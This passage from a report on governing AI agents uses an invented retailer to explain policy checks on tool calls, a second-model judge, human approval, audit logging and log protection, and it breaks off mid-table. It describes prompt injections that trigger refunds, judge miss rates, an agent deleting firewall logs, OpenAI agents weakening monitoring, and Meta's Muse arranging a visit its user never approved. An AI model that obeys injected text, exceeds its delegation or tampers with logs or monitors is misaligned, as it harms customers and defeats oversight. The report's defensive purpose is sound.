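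The paper covers five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate access, logging their actions, and tracking the origin of the prompts and data they use. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, the standards under consideration include OpenID Connect, which handles logins, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems. The project starts with agents inside a company, which can control both the agents and the systems they enter. It may later cover outside agents from untrusted sources, such as those logging in to bank accounts.

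The concept paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST received more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST published ten design principles that draw on these responses on 27 October 2026. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and staff should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies.

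The practice guide has yet to appear. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. The retailer can already create separate accounts, narrow their scopes and keep a register, but before designing a process that depends on token exchange and proof of possession, it should ask each vendor whether its product supports them.

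## Checking actions before they run

A policy check is software outside the model that tests each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. The check can take into account facts that a token with a £100 limit can't show, such as how much the support agent has already refunded that day or whether the ticket came from the person who placed the order.

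### Where the check sits

The check sits between the runtime and the business system. When the model outputs a refund request, the runtime passes it to the check with the agent's name and the ticket number. The check looks up the facts it needs and forwards the call only if the rules allow it. It should also hold the credential for the order system, so that a call that skips the check cannot log in.

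The retailer would also benefit from writing the limits into the agent's instructions, because the agent would make fewer requests that the check refuses, but the instructions can't replace the check. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, object that relying on instructions leaves the same model to read untrusted text and enforce its own limits. A hidden sentence that gets the model to pay a refund may also get it to ignore the limit. The check avoids this problem because its code only compares the refund amount with the limit and doesn't read the text.

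The agent's name has to come from the runtime, not from anything the model writes. Otherwise the content agent could call itself the support agent and get the support agent's rules. If the check can't identify the agent, load the rules or reach the order system, it should block the call. A fault in the check will then delay some legitimate refunds, but those are easier to fix than refunds issued without a check.

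### A rule for refunds

The retailer's rule uses the invented limits from its permission table. The check starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies.

1. Block the refund if the order doesn't belong to the verified sender of the ticket.
2. Block it if the order already has a refund, arrived more than 30 days ago or cost less than the requested amount.
3. Ask a person if the amount is over £100.
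4. Ask a person if this refund would take the day's automatic refunds above £4,000.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

Suppose the agent makes three calls one afternoon, when it has already paid £1,310 in automatic refunds.

| Call | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £60 on order 48213 | The sender's own order, £60 paid, no earlier refund. The day's total would be £1,370 | Line 5: allow |
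| Refund £75 on order 47960 | The order belongs to the sender's neighbour | Line 1: block |
| Refund £180 on order 51907 | The sender's own order, £180 paid, no earlier refund, but over £100 | Line 3: ask a person |

The check blocks the second call whether it comes from a customer's lie, a hidden instruction or a wrong digit in the model's output. Line 2 would also block the £600 refund with the misplaced decimal point, because the customer paid only £60. But no line tests whether the zip is broken, so a customer who lies about her own jacket still gets £60.

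The check has to add each refund to the daily total before it releases the call. Otherwise, refunds that arrive at the same moment can together exceed the daily limit. For example, if the total is £3,950 and the check compares two £40 refunds with that figure separately, both pass and the total reaches £4,030. If a refund fails, the check has to subtract its amount from the total.

### Why each call needs a new decision

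In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued for complete mediation, which means checking every access at the point of use instead of reusing an earlier decision. Surapani and colleagues apply this principle to agents by treating each tool call as a separate decision. This is slower than deciding once, when the agent starts work.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the danger with their hypothetical support-ticket agent, whose scheduling component an attacker takes over. The agent keeps relying on decisions stored at start-up, so it can call account-management functions that should require verification for every request. Checking each call when it is made would give the company a chance to refuse it.

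Most of the facts the refund rule depends on can change within minutes, for example when an employee refunds an order by phone or a customer closes the ticket. If the check updated the daily total only once an hour, an attack that began just after an update could push refunds far past £4,000 before the next update.

An approved call also needs a second check just before it runs. Maya Osei might approve the £180 refund at 14:02, a few minutes after a colleague has refunded the same coat by hand, so the retailer applies lines 1 and 2 again. The approval should also cover only the call that Osei saw, so if the agent changes the amount to £190, it has to ask again. Millstone and colleagues require a system to tie each approval to every detail of the held call that matters to the policy, and an approval can't override a block by whoever is responsible for the data.

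### What fixed rules stop and what they cost

A perfect check would require knowing in advance which actions a task needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines $T_q$ as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request $q$. Any call outside $T_q$ exceeds the agent's proper authority. $T_q$ is usually unknown before the agent starts, so every real system approximates it.

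According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent, a 2025 system, automatically narrows an agent's permissions during a task and expands them only with approval. Ji and colleagues group it with several systems that enforce written policies. They object that most of these focus on simple injections and often examine single exchanges between an agent and a tool. Such a check could miss an instruction that passes from the retailer's support agent through an internal note to the newsletter, because each step looks acceptable by itself.

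Their own system, SEAGENT, tracks the whole path that information takes between agents, tools and databases. An administrator labels each of these with security attributes. As the agents work, the software records the information flows as a graph, and rules specify which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. The retailer could write a rule requiring approval for any path from a customer's ticket to a mass mailing, however many agents are in between.

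In tests on existing benchmarks, no attack succeeded against SEAGENT, and it completed as many tasks as an agent with no protection. False alarms were very rare in most scenarios, and SEAGENT took about as long as the unprotected system in the tests with several agents. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that puts each tool behind its own model, lost up to 34% in task success and wrongly flagged up to 20% of actions when tasks needed several tools.

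The perfect score doesn't cover every way an agent can exceed its authority, because Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile text prompts them to. This leaves out mistakes, such as the marketing agent emailing 80,000 people instead of 1,900, and persistent agents that look for a way round an obstacle. A real attacker could also study the rules and adapt.

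Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, did include agents that overstep without an attacker. Their check uses two policies. The person responsible for the data writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do. The person who builds an agent writes the second, which can only narrow the first. If the outcomes run from strict to lenient as block, hold, allow, the result in simplified form is the stricter of the two:

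$$g = \min(g_{\text{owner}}, g_{\text{agent}})$$

At the retailer, the finance manager could set the £100 limit, and Osei could lower it to £50 for her agent but not raise it to £200. The check also applies to returned data, removing records and fields before the model receives them.

The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. In 20 of the tasks, an attacker adapted to the agent's responses. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials failed when only a prompt restrained the agent, compared with 0.2% when the check was used.

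The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. This drop overstates the loss, because some of the tasks finished without the check involved data the agent should never have had. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

Some information still leaked. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed without ever receiving it, and in another trial the agent learned something from the number of rows returned. The evaluation also left out cumulative limits, human approval, and controls on changes to live systems. Lines 3 and 4 of the retailer's rule depend on these, so the results are better evidence for line 1 than for lines 3 and 4.

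### Using a second model as the judge

A rule can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't detect that a reply promises 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30. A second model can check whether the reply fits the task. The best-documented example of such a check is auto mode in Claude Code, the setting that Trajectory Labs tested against injections.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines the two methods. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, and a second model judges riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they might lead the second model to allow something it shouldn't, and removes the results of earlier calls because injected text usually arrives in them.

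The judge first makes a quick decision to allow or block each call, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks a call, it reviews that call again, this time reasoning through it. Most calls pass at the first stage, which limits the extra computation. Anthropic tested both stages on calls from its own staff and on invented attempts to send data out.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
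|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If the retailer's 20,000 daily calls were like these, the first stage alone would wrongly block 1,700 of them, and both stages together would wrongly block 80. However, the two stages together also miss more actions than the first alone. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

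In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and approval of one action doesn't cover similar actions later.

The judge's miss rate varies widely with the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, and that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more context. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports as 81%. This was partly because file edits bypass the judge. The retailer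 can't assume any of these rates for customer support. It would learn more by running a judge on a few hundred of its own past calls, mixed with bad ones written by staff.

The retailer also can't copy Anthropic's design unchanged. In Claude Code, the person typing is usually entitled to authorise the work, so the judge can treat that person's messages as evidence of consent. A customer who writes to the shop can ask for a refund but can't authorise one. The retailer's judge would have to use the written refund policy to decide what is authorised, and treat the ticket as a claim. It would still have to read the ticket, so an attacker could use the ticket to influence it. Sub-agents raise a similar problem because the main agent's instructions look like a user's, so Anthropic checks those instructions when the main agent hands them over.

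The two designs also differ in how much information they give a blocked agent. Anthropic's returns the reason for the block with an instruction to find a safer way, and brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Millstone and colleagues' returns only a failure message, so that the agent gets no information about the policy. For the retailer, a short fixed message such as "this refund needs approval" is probably enough. If the message gave the exact threshold, the agent might try to split £180 into two refunds of £90, although line 2 would stop the second.

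The retailer uses fixed rules to check anything it can count or look up, and a judge to check the wording of replies and campaigns. The judge can block a call that the rules allow, but it can't override a block by the rules.

### Approval as a limited resource

If the retailer handles 400 refunds a day in the weeks after Christmas and 12% of them exceed £100, there are 48 refunds to review each day, which takes 96 minutes at two minutes each. Reviewing the usual 25 address changes as well brings the daily total to nearly two and a half hours.

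The daily cap would add far more reviews. The other 352 refunds would total £15,840 at the usual average of £45, so the check would allow about 88 and send the remaining 264 to a person. Reviewing those would take almost nine hours. The retailer has to raise the cap before the busy season, even though this increases the amount an attacker could take.

People reviewing an agent's actions run short of attention as well as time. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. To test whether people approve prompts carelessly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission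 prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Osei knows refunds well and might do much better. But the fall during a session is worrying for anyone with 48 requests to review, so the retailer could spread them over the day and among several people. It could also measure the problem by occasionally adding a false request that the software would never run, such as a refund for a coat that was never sold, and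 counting how often somebody rejects it.

Another way to save attention is to ask less often. Raising the limit from £100 to £150 might halve the 48 reviews if half of those refunds fall in between, at the cost of larger unreviewed mistakes. Parkinson and colleagues propose something more elaborate, in which temporary extra access uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent's owner gets a single combined request when the budget runs out. Access costs more as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If $\phi$ is the share of the combination already present, the price multiplier is

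$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

Under the rule of two, the price is 1.5 times the base price for a session with one of the three risky properties and three times the base price for a session with two. The software does not allow a session to have all three. This might reduce interruptions, but someone has to set the prices.

### What an approval request must show

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But a plan describes a result that people can judge, while a single command often means little by itself. A manager learns less from a request to "run campaign 311" than from "send the strap warning to 80,000 people; you asked for 1,900".

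For the coat refund, Osei might see the following.

| Item | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund £180 to the original card for order 51907 |
| Reason for asking | The amount is over £100 |
| Customer's message | "The seam split the first time I wore it", with a photograph |
| Order record | One coat, £180, delivered 21 November 2026, no earlier refund |
| Customer's history | Two other refunds this year, £95 in total |
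| Can staff undo it? | Rarely |
| Expires | 4 December 2026, 17:00 |

The software fills in the action from the call and the order details from the order system. It leaves out the agent's argument for the refund, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its judge. Osei can open the argument separately.

Approval requests and answers should go through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write to. An "approved" reply on a ticket isn't enough, because the support agent can post on tickets itself. If nobody answers before the deadline, the request lapses and the agent tells the customer that a colleague will be in touch.

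### Standing approvals and the Muse keyboard sale

People who tire of repeated permission requests often give standing permission instead. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge.

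Standing approvals can also cause problems outside programming. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Lautier writes in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that Muse accepted CA$10 for a keyboard listed at CA$15 and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Mint puts the offer at $600, but the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show the CA$15 listing.

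The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 one evening. Robb wasn't available and didn't know about the visit. At 9:27 an automatic reply from his account told the buyer "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave him a bad rating. This account comes from Muse's own message to Robb, as recounted in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

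Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explains that this permission covered a reply template containing the address he had supplied as a pickup location. He thought he was letting Muse answer questions, and expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

David Singleton, an executive on Meta's Muse team, first replied that in similar reports Muse had followed direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was there. After reviewing the case, Singleton said there had been "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta did admit that Muse had wrongly indicated that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another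 item, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

Singleton and Robb can both be right. The software had permission to send the messages, but Robb would never have approved the visit, so arranging it was unauthorised even if every control worked as designed. Permission to reply to a buyer is broader than it sounds, because a reply can set a price, give out an address or make an appointment.

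Under the current controls, described in Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. A time limit is useful, but it wouldn't have helped Robb, whose trouble began within a day. He needed a permission that covered answers about the keyboard but not his address or his price.

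The retailer can build standing approvals that way. Suppose the rucksack with the faulty strap cost £120, so every refund for it needs Osei's approval. She could approve in advance up to 200 refunds of at most £120 each, for orders containing that rucksack, until 31 December. Before she confirms, the screen shows the most this could cost, £24,000. The approval then becomes a temporary line in the refund rule, and the check still verifies the order's owner and looks for any earlier refund on every call.

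## Recording actions so that they can be traced

Someone may have to explain the result of a policy check months after it ran. Suppose the retailer's accountant asks in February why the company refunded £180 on order 51907. The order system lists the refund, but not the customer's complaint, the rule that sent the refund to Maya Osei for review or the request she approved. The retailer can answer only if its software saved those facts at the time.

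Running an agent again wouldn't recover missing records of its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because the model's output is partly random and the systems around it keep changing.

Surapani and colleagues want companies to be able to trace every important action to a person, show that it stayed within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three. They also distinguish two paths that meet at each tool call. Authority passes from a person through the agent to the tool, while information reaches the model from messages, documents and earlier results. Staff need a record of the path of authority to find out who approved a refund, but they also need a record of the path of information, because otherwise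 a refund triggered by an injected instruction would look routine.

### A complete record of one refund

The table shows the record for the £180 refund, with invented details.

| Field | Value for this refund | What staff can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:41 UTC | Putting the call in order with events in other systems |
| Agent identity | support-agent | Telling the agent's actions from those of staff and other programs |
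| Person represented | maya.osei | Finding out whose rights the agent used |
| Task identifier | task-7f3c19, from ticket 88214 | Finding the other calls in the same task |
| Model and prompt version | The supplier's full model name, and version 37 of the retailer's instructions | Checking whether a problem began after a change to either |
| Tool | `refunds.create`, connector version 2.4.1 | Finding every call that went through a faulty connector |
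| Arguments | Order 51907, £180.00, original card | Comparing the request with the customer's order |
| Text that prompted the call | Ticket 88214, message 1 ("The seam split the first time I wore it"), with a link to everything else the model had read | Looking for injected instructions |
| Policy decision | Refund rule version 9, line 3: ask a person. Lines 1 and 2 passed again at 14:02:40 | Finding the rule that applied on that day |
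| Approver | maya.osei at 14:02:05, for order 51907 and at most £180 | Confirming that the approval covered this call |
| Result | Refund R-20931 created, order changed from "delivered" to "refunded", £180 sent to the payment provider | Reversing or correcting the change |

The accountant can now trace the refund. The customer who opened ticket 88214 asked for it, saying that a seam had split. Line 3 required a person's approval, and Osei approved this order and amount 36 seconds before the call ran. The call changed the order's status and sent £180 to the customer's card. The record can't prove that the seam split, so the accountant would have to look at the customer's photograph to check.

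Osei is both the approver and the person represented here, but different people can hold these roles. If Ines Falk orders a campaign and a colleague approves it, the record should name both. For a routine £60 refund, the software should write "none, refund policy applies" in both fields, because an empty field could also mean that the recording failed.

The text that prompted the call is the hardest field to fill in, because nobody can reliably determine which sentence led a model to choose a call, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. The runtime therefore saves everything the model had received by that point and notes which ticket started the task. It has to save the exact text, because a screenshot of the ticket would not show an instruction written in white on a white background.

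The runtime should save the first ten fields before it sends the call and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the saved record will have no result, so staff will know to check the order system. The record may include the token's identification number but never the token itself.

### Why the retailer needs two logs

The record above is from the agent log, which the runtime keeps. This log contains instructions, model output, tool calls and results. The order system, the email platform and the website each keep an account log, which lists what happened in that system, whoever or whatever caused it.

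| Event | Agent log | Account log |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction leads to a £60 refund | The instruction and the call | An ordinary refund |
| The policy check blocks a refund | The request and the reason for the block | Nothing, because the call never arrived |
| The runtime stops waiting after 30 seconds, but the order system completes the refund a second later | A failed call | A completed refund |
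| A contractor uses a copied key to send a campaign | Nothing | A campaign that appears to come from the marketing agent |
| An employee changes the agent's draft before publishing it | The original draft | The published article and the employee's name |

If the retailer kept only the agent log, it would miss the contractor's campaign and believe that the delayed refund had failed. The account log alone would give it no evidence of the hidden instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly note that tools may do things outside the part of the system that the company monitors.

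A shared task identifier links the two logs. The runtime creates a random identifier when a task starts and attaches it to every call. If the order system has a reference or notes field, the connector writes the identifier there. An employee who finds refund R-20931 in the order system can then search the agent log for its identifier, task-7f3c19, and read the whole task, including the calls before the refund.

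Some systems have nowhere to put an identifier. The runtime can instead save the number the system returns, such as R-20931, and staff can search for that. This fails when the connection drops before the number arrives, as with the refund that finished after 30 seconds. Staff would then have to match the time, order and amount, which is slower and can produce false matches when two refunds are alike.

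Each call needs a number that the runtime uses only once, as well as a task identifier, because a thief who has seen the identifier could copy it into an unauthorised call. Reconciliation, which matches account logs against agent logs and approved tasks, can then detect a second refund that reuses an old task's identifier.

When work passes between agents, the records also have to link their tasks. For example, a sentence from a ticket might be copied into a note, then a draft and then the newsletter, in three tasks with three identifiers. Each task's log would look normal on its own. If each record also lists the identifiers of the tasks whose text the agent read, staff can trace the sentence from the newsletter back to the ticket.

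### What business platforms record and for how long

Account logs differ in what they contain, and vendors delete many of them on a schedule. The table gives some vendors' standard terms as of 2025. These vary by plan and sometimes change, so the retailer should check its own contracts.

| Platform | What it records | How long it keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Logins, administrators' changes, connected apps, activity on files | Six months for most logs |
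| Microsoft 365 | Actions by users and administrators | 180 days, or a year for the main services on a premium plan |
| Zendesk, a help desk | Replies and changes on each ticket | As long as the ticket exists |
| WordPress | Earlier versions of each article, with their authors | Until someone deletes them |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Inputs and outputs, kept to detect abuse | Up to 30 days by default |

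Slack offers an audit log only on its most expensive plan, and the log covers administrative and security events but not the text of messages. WordPress has no general log of logins and deletions unless the company installs one. OpenAI keeps the data in the last row for its own purposes, so a customer can't treat it as a backup of the agent log.

Many account logs record changes but not reads, so they miss data theft in which an agent or a thief may read thousands of records without changing any. Microsoft once logged access to individual emails only for customers on its premium plans. In June 2023 those logs helped the US State Department discover that hackers were reading its email, and the next month Microsoft agreed to give more customers access to such logs.

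Six months may also be too short. If the contractor waits that long to use the old key, the records from when it was made may be gone when staff investigate. The retailer therefore copies its account logs into its own storage every night. Before an agent goes live, somebody should make one test call of each kind and confirm that each one appears in the account log under the right name.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

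Logs from different agent products are hard to combine if each vendor names the fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Spans from the same task share a trace identifier, so a tool can display the whole task as a tree of model calls and tool calls.

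OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent that makes them. The retailer's fields only partly match these conventions.

| The retailer's field | Nearest OpenTelemetry field | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span | Always |
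| Agent identity | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` | When available |
| Person represented | None | |
| Task identifier | The trace identifier, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The first always, the second when available |
| Model and prompt version | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the company opts in |
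| Text that prompted the call | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Only if the company opts in |
| Policy decision | None | |
| Approver | None | |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type` | The first only if the company opts in, the second whenever the call fails |

With the default settings, the retailer would learn that the support agent called the refund tool at 14:02:41 and that the call succeeded, but not which order the agent refunded or how much it paid. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* explains that the format suits developers better than auditors. A developer tracing a fault needs to know which version of the software ran, whereas an auditor needs to know who authorised the action and under what limits. The retailer can add its own fields for the person, the policy decision and the approver, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

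Debugging also needs fewer records than auditing. Companies often save only a sample of their traces to reduce costs, and a tenth of the requests is usually enough to find out why a website is slow. But a retailer that kept only a tenth of its refund records could not explain most of its refunds, so it should turn sampling off for the agents' calls.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. The article appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports data in this format. Wang also describes conventions for passing trace identifiers through MCP. These would let the retailer follow a task from the runtime into the connector if both support them, but the order system would still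 have to save the identifier itself.

The conventions are a sensible starting point for a new system, since adopting the common names takes little work. The retailer should note which version it uses, so that a later change of names doesn't break its searches.

### Keeping logs and alerts out of the agent's reach

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs even when the request comes from someone outside the IT team.

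An agent may also damage monitoring without being asked to. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing routine coding had weakened its monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The retailer applies this in its permission table by withholding every operation that changes a log, its retention period or the rules that raise alerts. It also withholds permission to read the logs, because they contain other customers' data and because text an attacker sent to one agent could act as an injected instruction when another agent reads it there.

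The runtime writes each agent log record to a separate storage account, using a credential that can add records but can't change or delete them. An attacker who took over the runtime could add false records but couldn't remove the true ones. The policy check runs on another machine and writes its own record of each decision, which the retailer can compare with the agent log. This follows the agencies' advice to use several independent monitoring systems.

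Append-only storage enforces the restriction in the storage service itself. Some cloud services let a customer lock each file for a set period, during which even the account's main administrator can't delete it. A mistake in the settings can be expensive or embarrassing, because nobody can delete a file that shouldn't have been stored. The retailer should try a one-day lock before it sets a 180-day one.

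A hash chain makes tampering visible where a lock isn't available. It uses the same kind of hash as a pinned connector. For each record $r_i$, the software calculates

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous record's hash, and the bars mean that the software joins the values on either side before hashing them. If somebody changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder with full control of the storage could recalculate the whole chain, so a different machine saves the latest hash every hour. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour of records without leaving a mismatch. The chain can't restore the original version of a changed record.

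The people who run the agents shouldn't administer the logs. Otherwise an employee who misused an agent could delete the evidence, and so could an attacker who stole that employee's login. A company with only one IT employee can't fully separate the two jobs, but it could give the finance manager sole control of the log storage account and lock the files.

The list of addresses that receive security alerts needs the same protection. Suppose the retailer keeps it as a contact list in its email platform, and a manager tells the marketing agent to remove lists that haven't had a campaign for a year. The agent may delete the alert list along with the others, and nobody notices because no more alerts arrive. The retailer should keep the list in a system that no agent can enter, send a test alert every week, and investigate if the test doesn't arrive.

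### How much there is to store

The retailer's 20,000 daily calls belong to about 2,000 tasks. Suppose each call's record takes 5 KB and each task's full transcript, with everything the model read and wrote, takes 200 KB. The records then take 100 MB a day and the transcripts 400 MB, for a total of 500 MB a day, or 90 GB over 180 days. That fits on an ordinary laptop and costs a few pounds a month in cloud storage.

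A log that saves the model's full input at every step would take up much more space, because the runtime sends the whole text again each time. In a ten-step task, the customer's first message would be stored ten times. If each step adds 20 KB, the saved inputs for one task come to 20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100 KB, more than five times the size of the transcript. The transcripts' share would rise from 400 MB to 2.2 GB a day. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards avoids the repetition without losing any information.

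Reading the transcripts is much harder than storing them. At six bytes a word, 400 MB a day is about 67 million words. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners find that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, so it is hard to extract useful information from them. The retailer therefore puts the eleven fields in a database that staff can search and sort. Staff open a transcript only when a record gives them a reason to.

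### Transcripts and privacy

An investigator would like every transcript kept for ever, but transcripts contain names, addresses, purchases and whatever else customers choose to mention. A customer who explains that she returned a coat because she lost weight during cancer treatment has put health information into the agent log.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in similar form, requires companies to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, but sets no fixed time limit. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. If the retailer can't search its transcripts by customer, it will struggle to answer either request.

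OpenTelemetry treats instructions, messages and model outputs as sensitive and by default does not record them. For live systems that need this content, it suggests storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

This arrangement suits the retailer. The locked, append-only log contains the eleven fields, with a link to the ticket's text and a hash of that text in place of the text itself. The transcripts go into a second store, where authorised staff can delete them. If the retailer deletes a customer's transcript, the refund record survives and the chain of hashes stays intact. The record is still personal data because it contains an order number, but it reveals much less than the transcript did.

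Before saving a transcript, the software should remove card numbers and passwords, which investigators seldom need. It shouldn't remove all odd-looking text, because that could delete an injected instruction.

The retailer then has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. A 30-day limit would better protect customers' privacy, but Anthropic found its model's false murder tip 72 days after the model sent it, six weeks after that limit would have deleted the transcript. This is only one case, but keeping transcripts for 90 days and records for 180 seems a reasonable start. This would take 54 GB instead of 90, but the saving is too small to matter, and the reason for the shorter limit on transcripts is privacy. If staff open an investigation, they copy the relevant transcripts to a case file before the 90 days run out.

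Few people need to read transcripts. Osei should be able to open the transcript for a disputed ticket, but searching all customers' transcripts could require a second person's agreement. The storage system should record who opens each transcript.

The logs also contain information about employees. They show how long Osei takes over each approval, how often she rejects one and whether she missed any of the retailer's false test requests. Managers could use these figures to improve the process or to discipline people. The retailer should decide which uses it will allow and tell staff before the recording starts. Transcripts from agents in workplace chat need particular care because they may include conversations between colleagues who have never used an agent.

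### Log-retention duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can apply to a British retailer if people in the EU use its agents' output, for example when the support agent answers a customer in Dublin. The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

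These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement. For AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

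The list doesn't include refunding jackets, drafting articles or sending newsletters, so the Act sets no retention period for the logs of the retailer's three agents, now or after 2027. That could change if the retailer gave them other work. An agent that screened applicants for Christmas jobs, or decided which customers could pay in instalments, would probably count as high-risk. Software that used the agent logs to assess staff might too, because Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the high-risk uses.

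The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The support agent must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that a company which puts its own brand on a chatbot takes on the provider's duties, even if another firm supplied the model. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The grace period for systems already on the market before August ended on 2 December 2026. These duties don't require the retailer to keep logs, but a record that the notice appeared in each conversation would help if a regulator asked.

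If the retailer starts using a high-risk system, it will need to lengthen its 180-day limit slightly, because six months can last up to 184 days.

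## Detecting unauthorised actions early

Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false murder tip, even though it had a complete transcript. The retailer wants to find an unauthorised refund or campaign within hours, among 20,000 tool calls a day. The table lists five methods and the kinds of unauthorised action each can detect.

| Method | Out-of-scope call | Off-task call | Injected call | Impostor call |
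|---|---|---|---|---|
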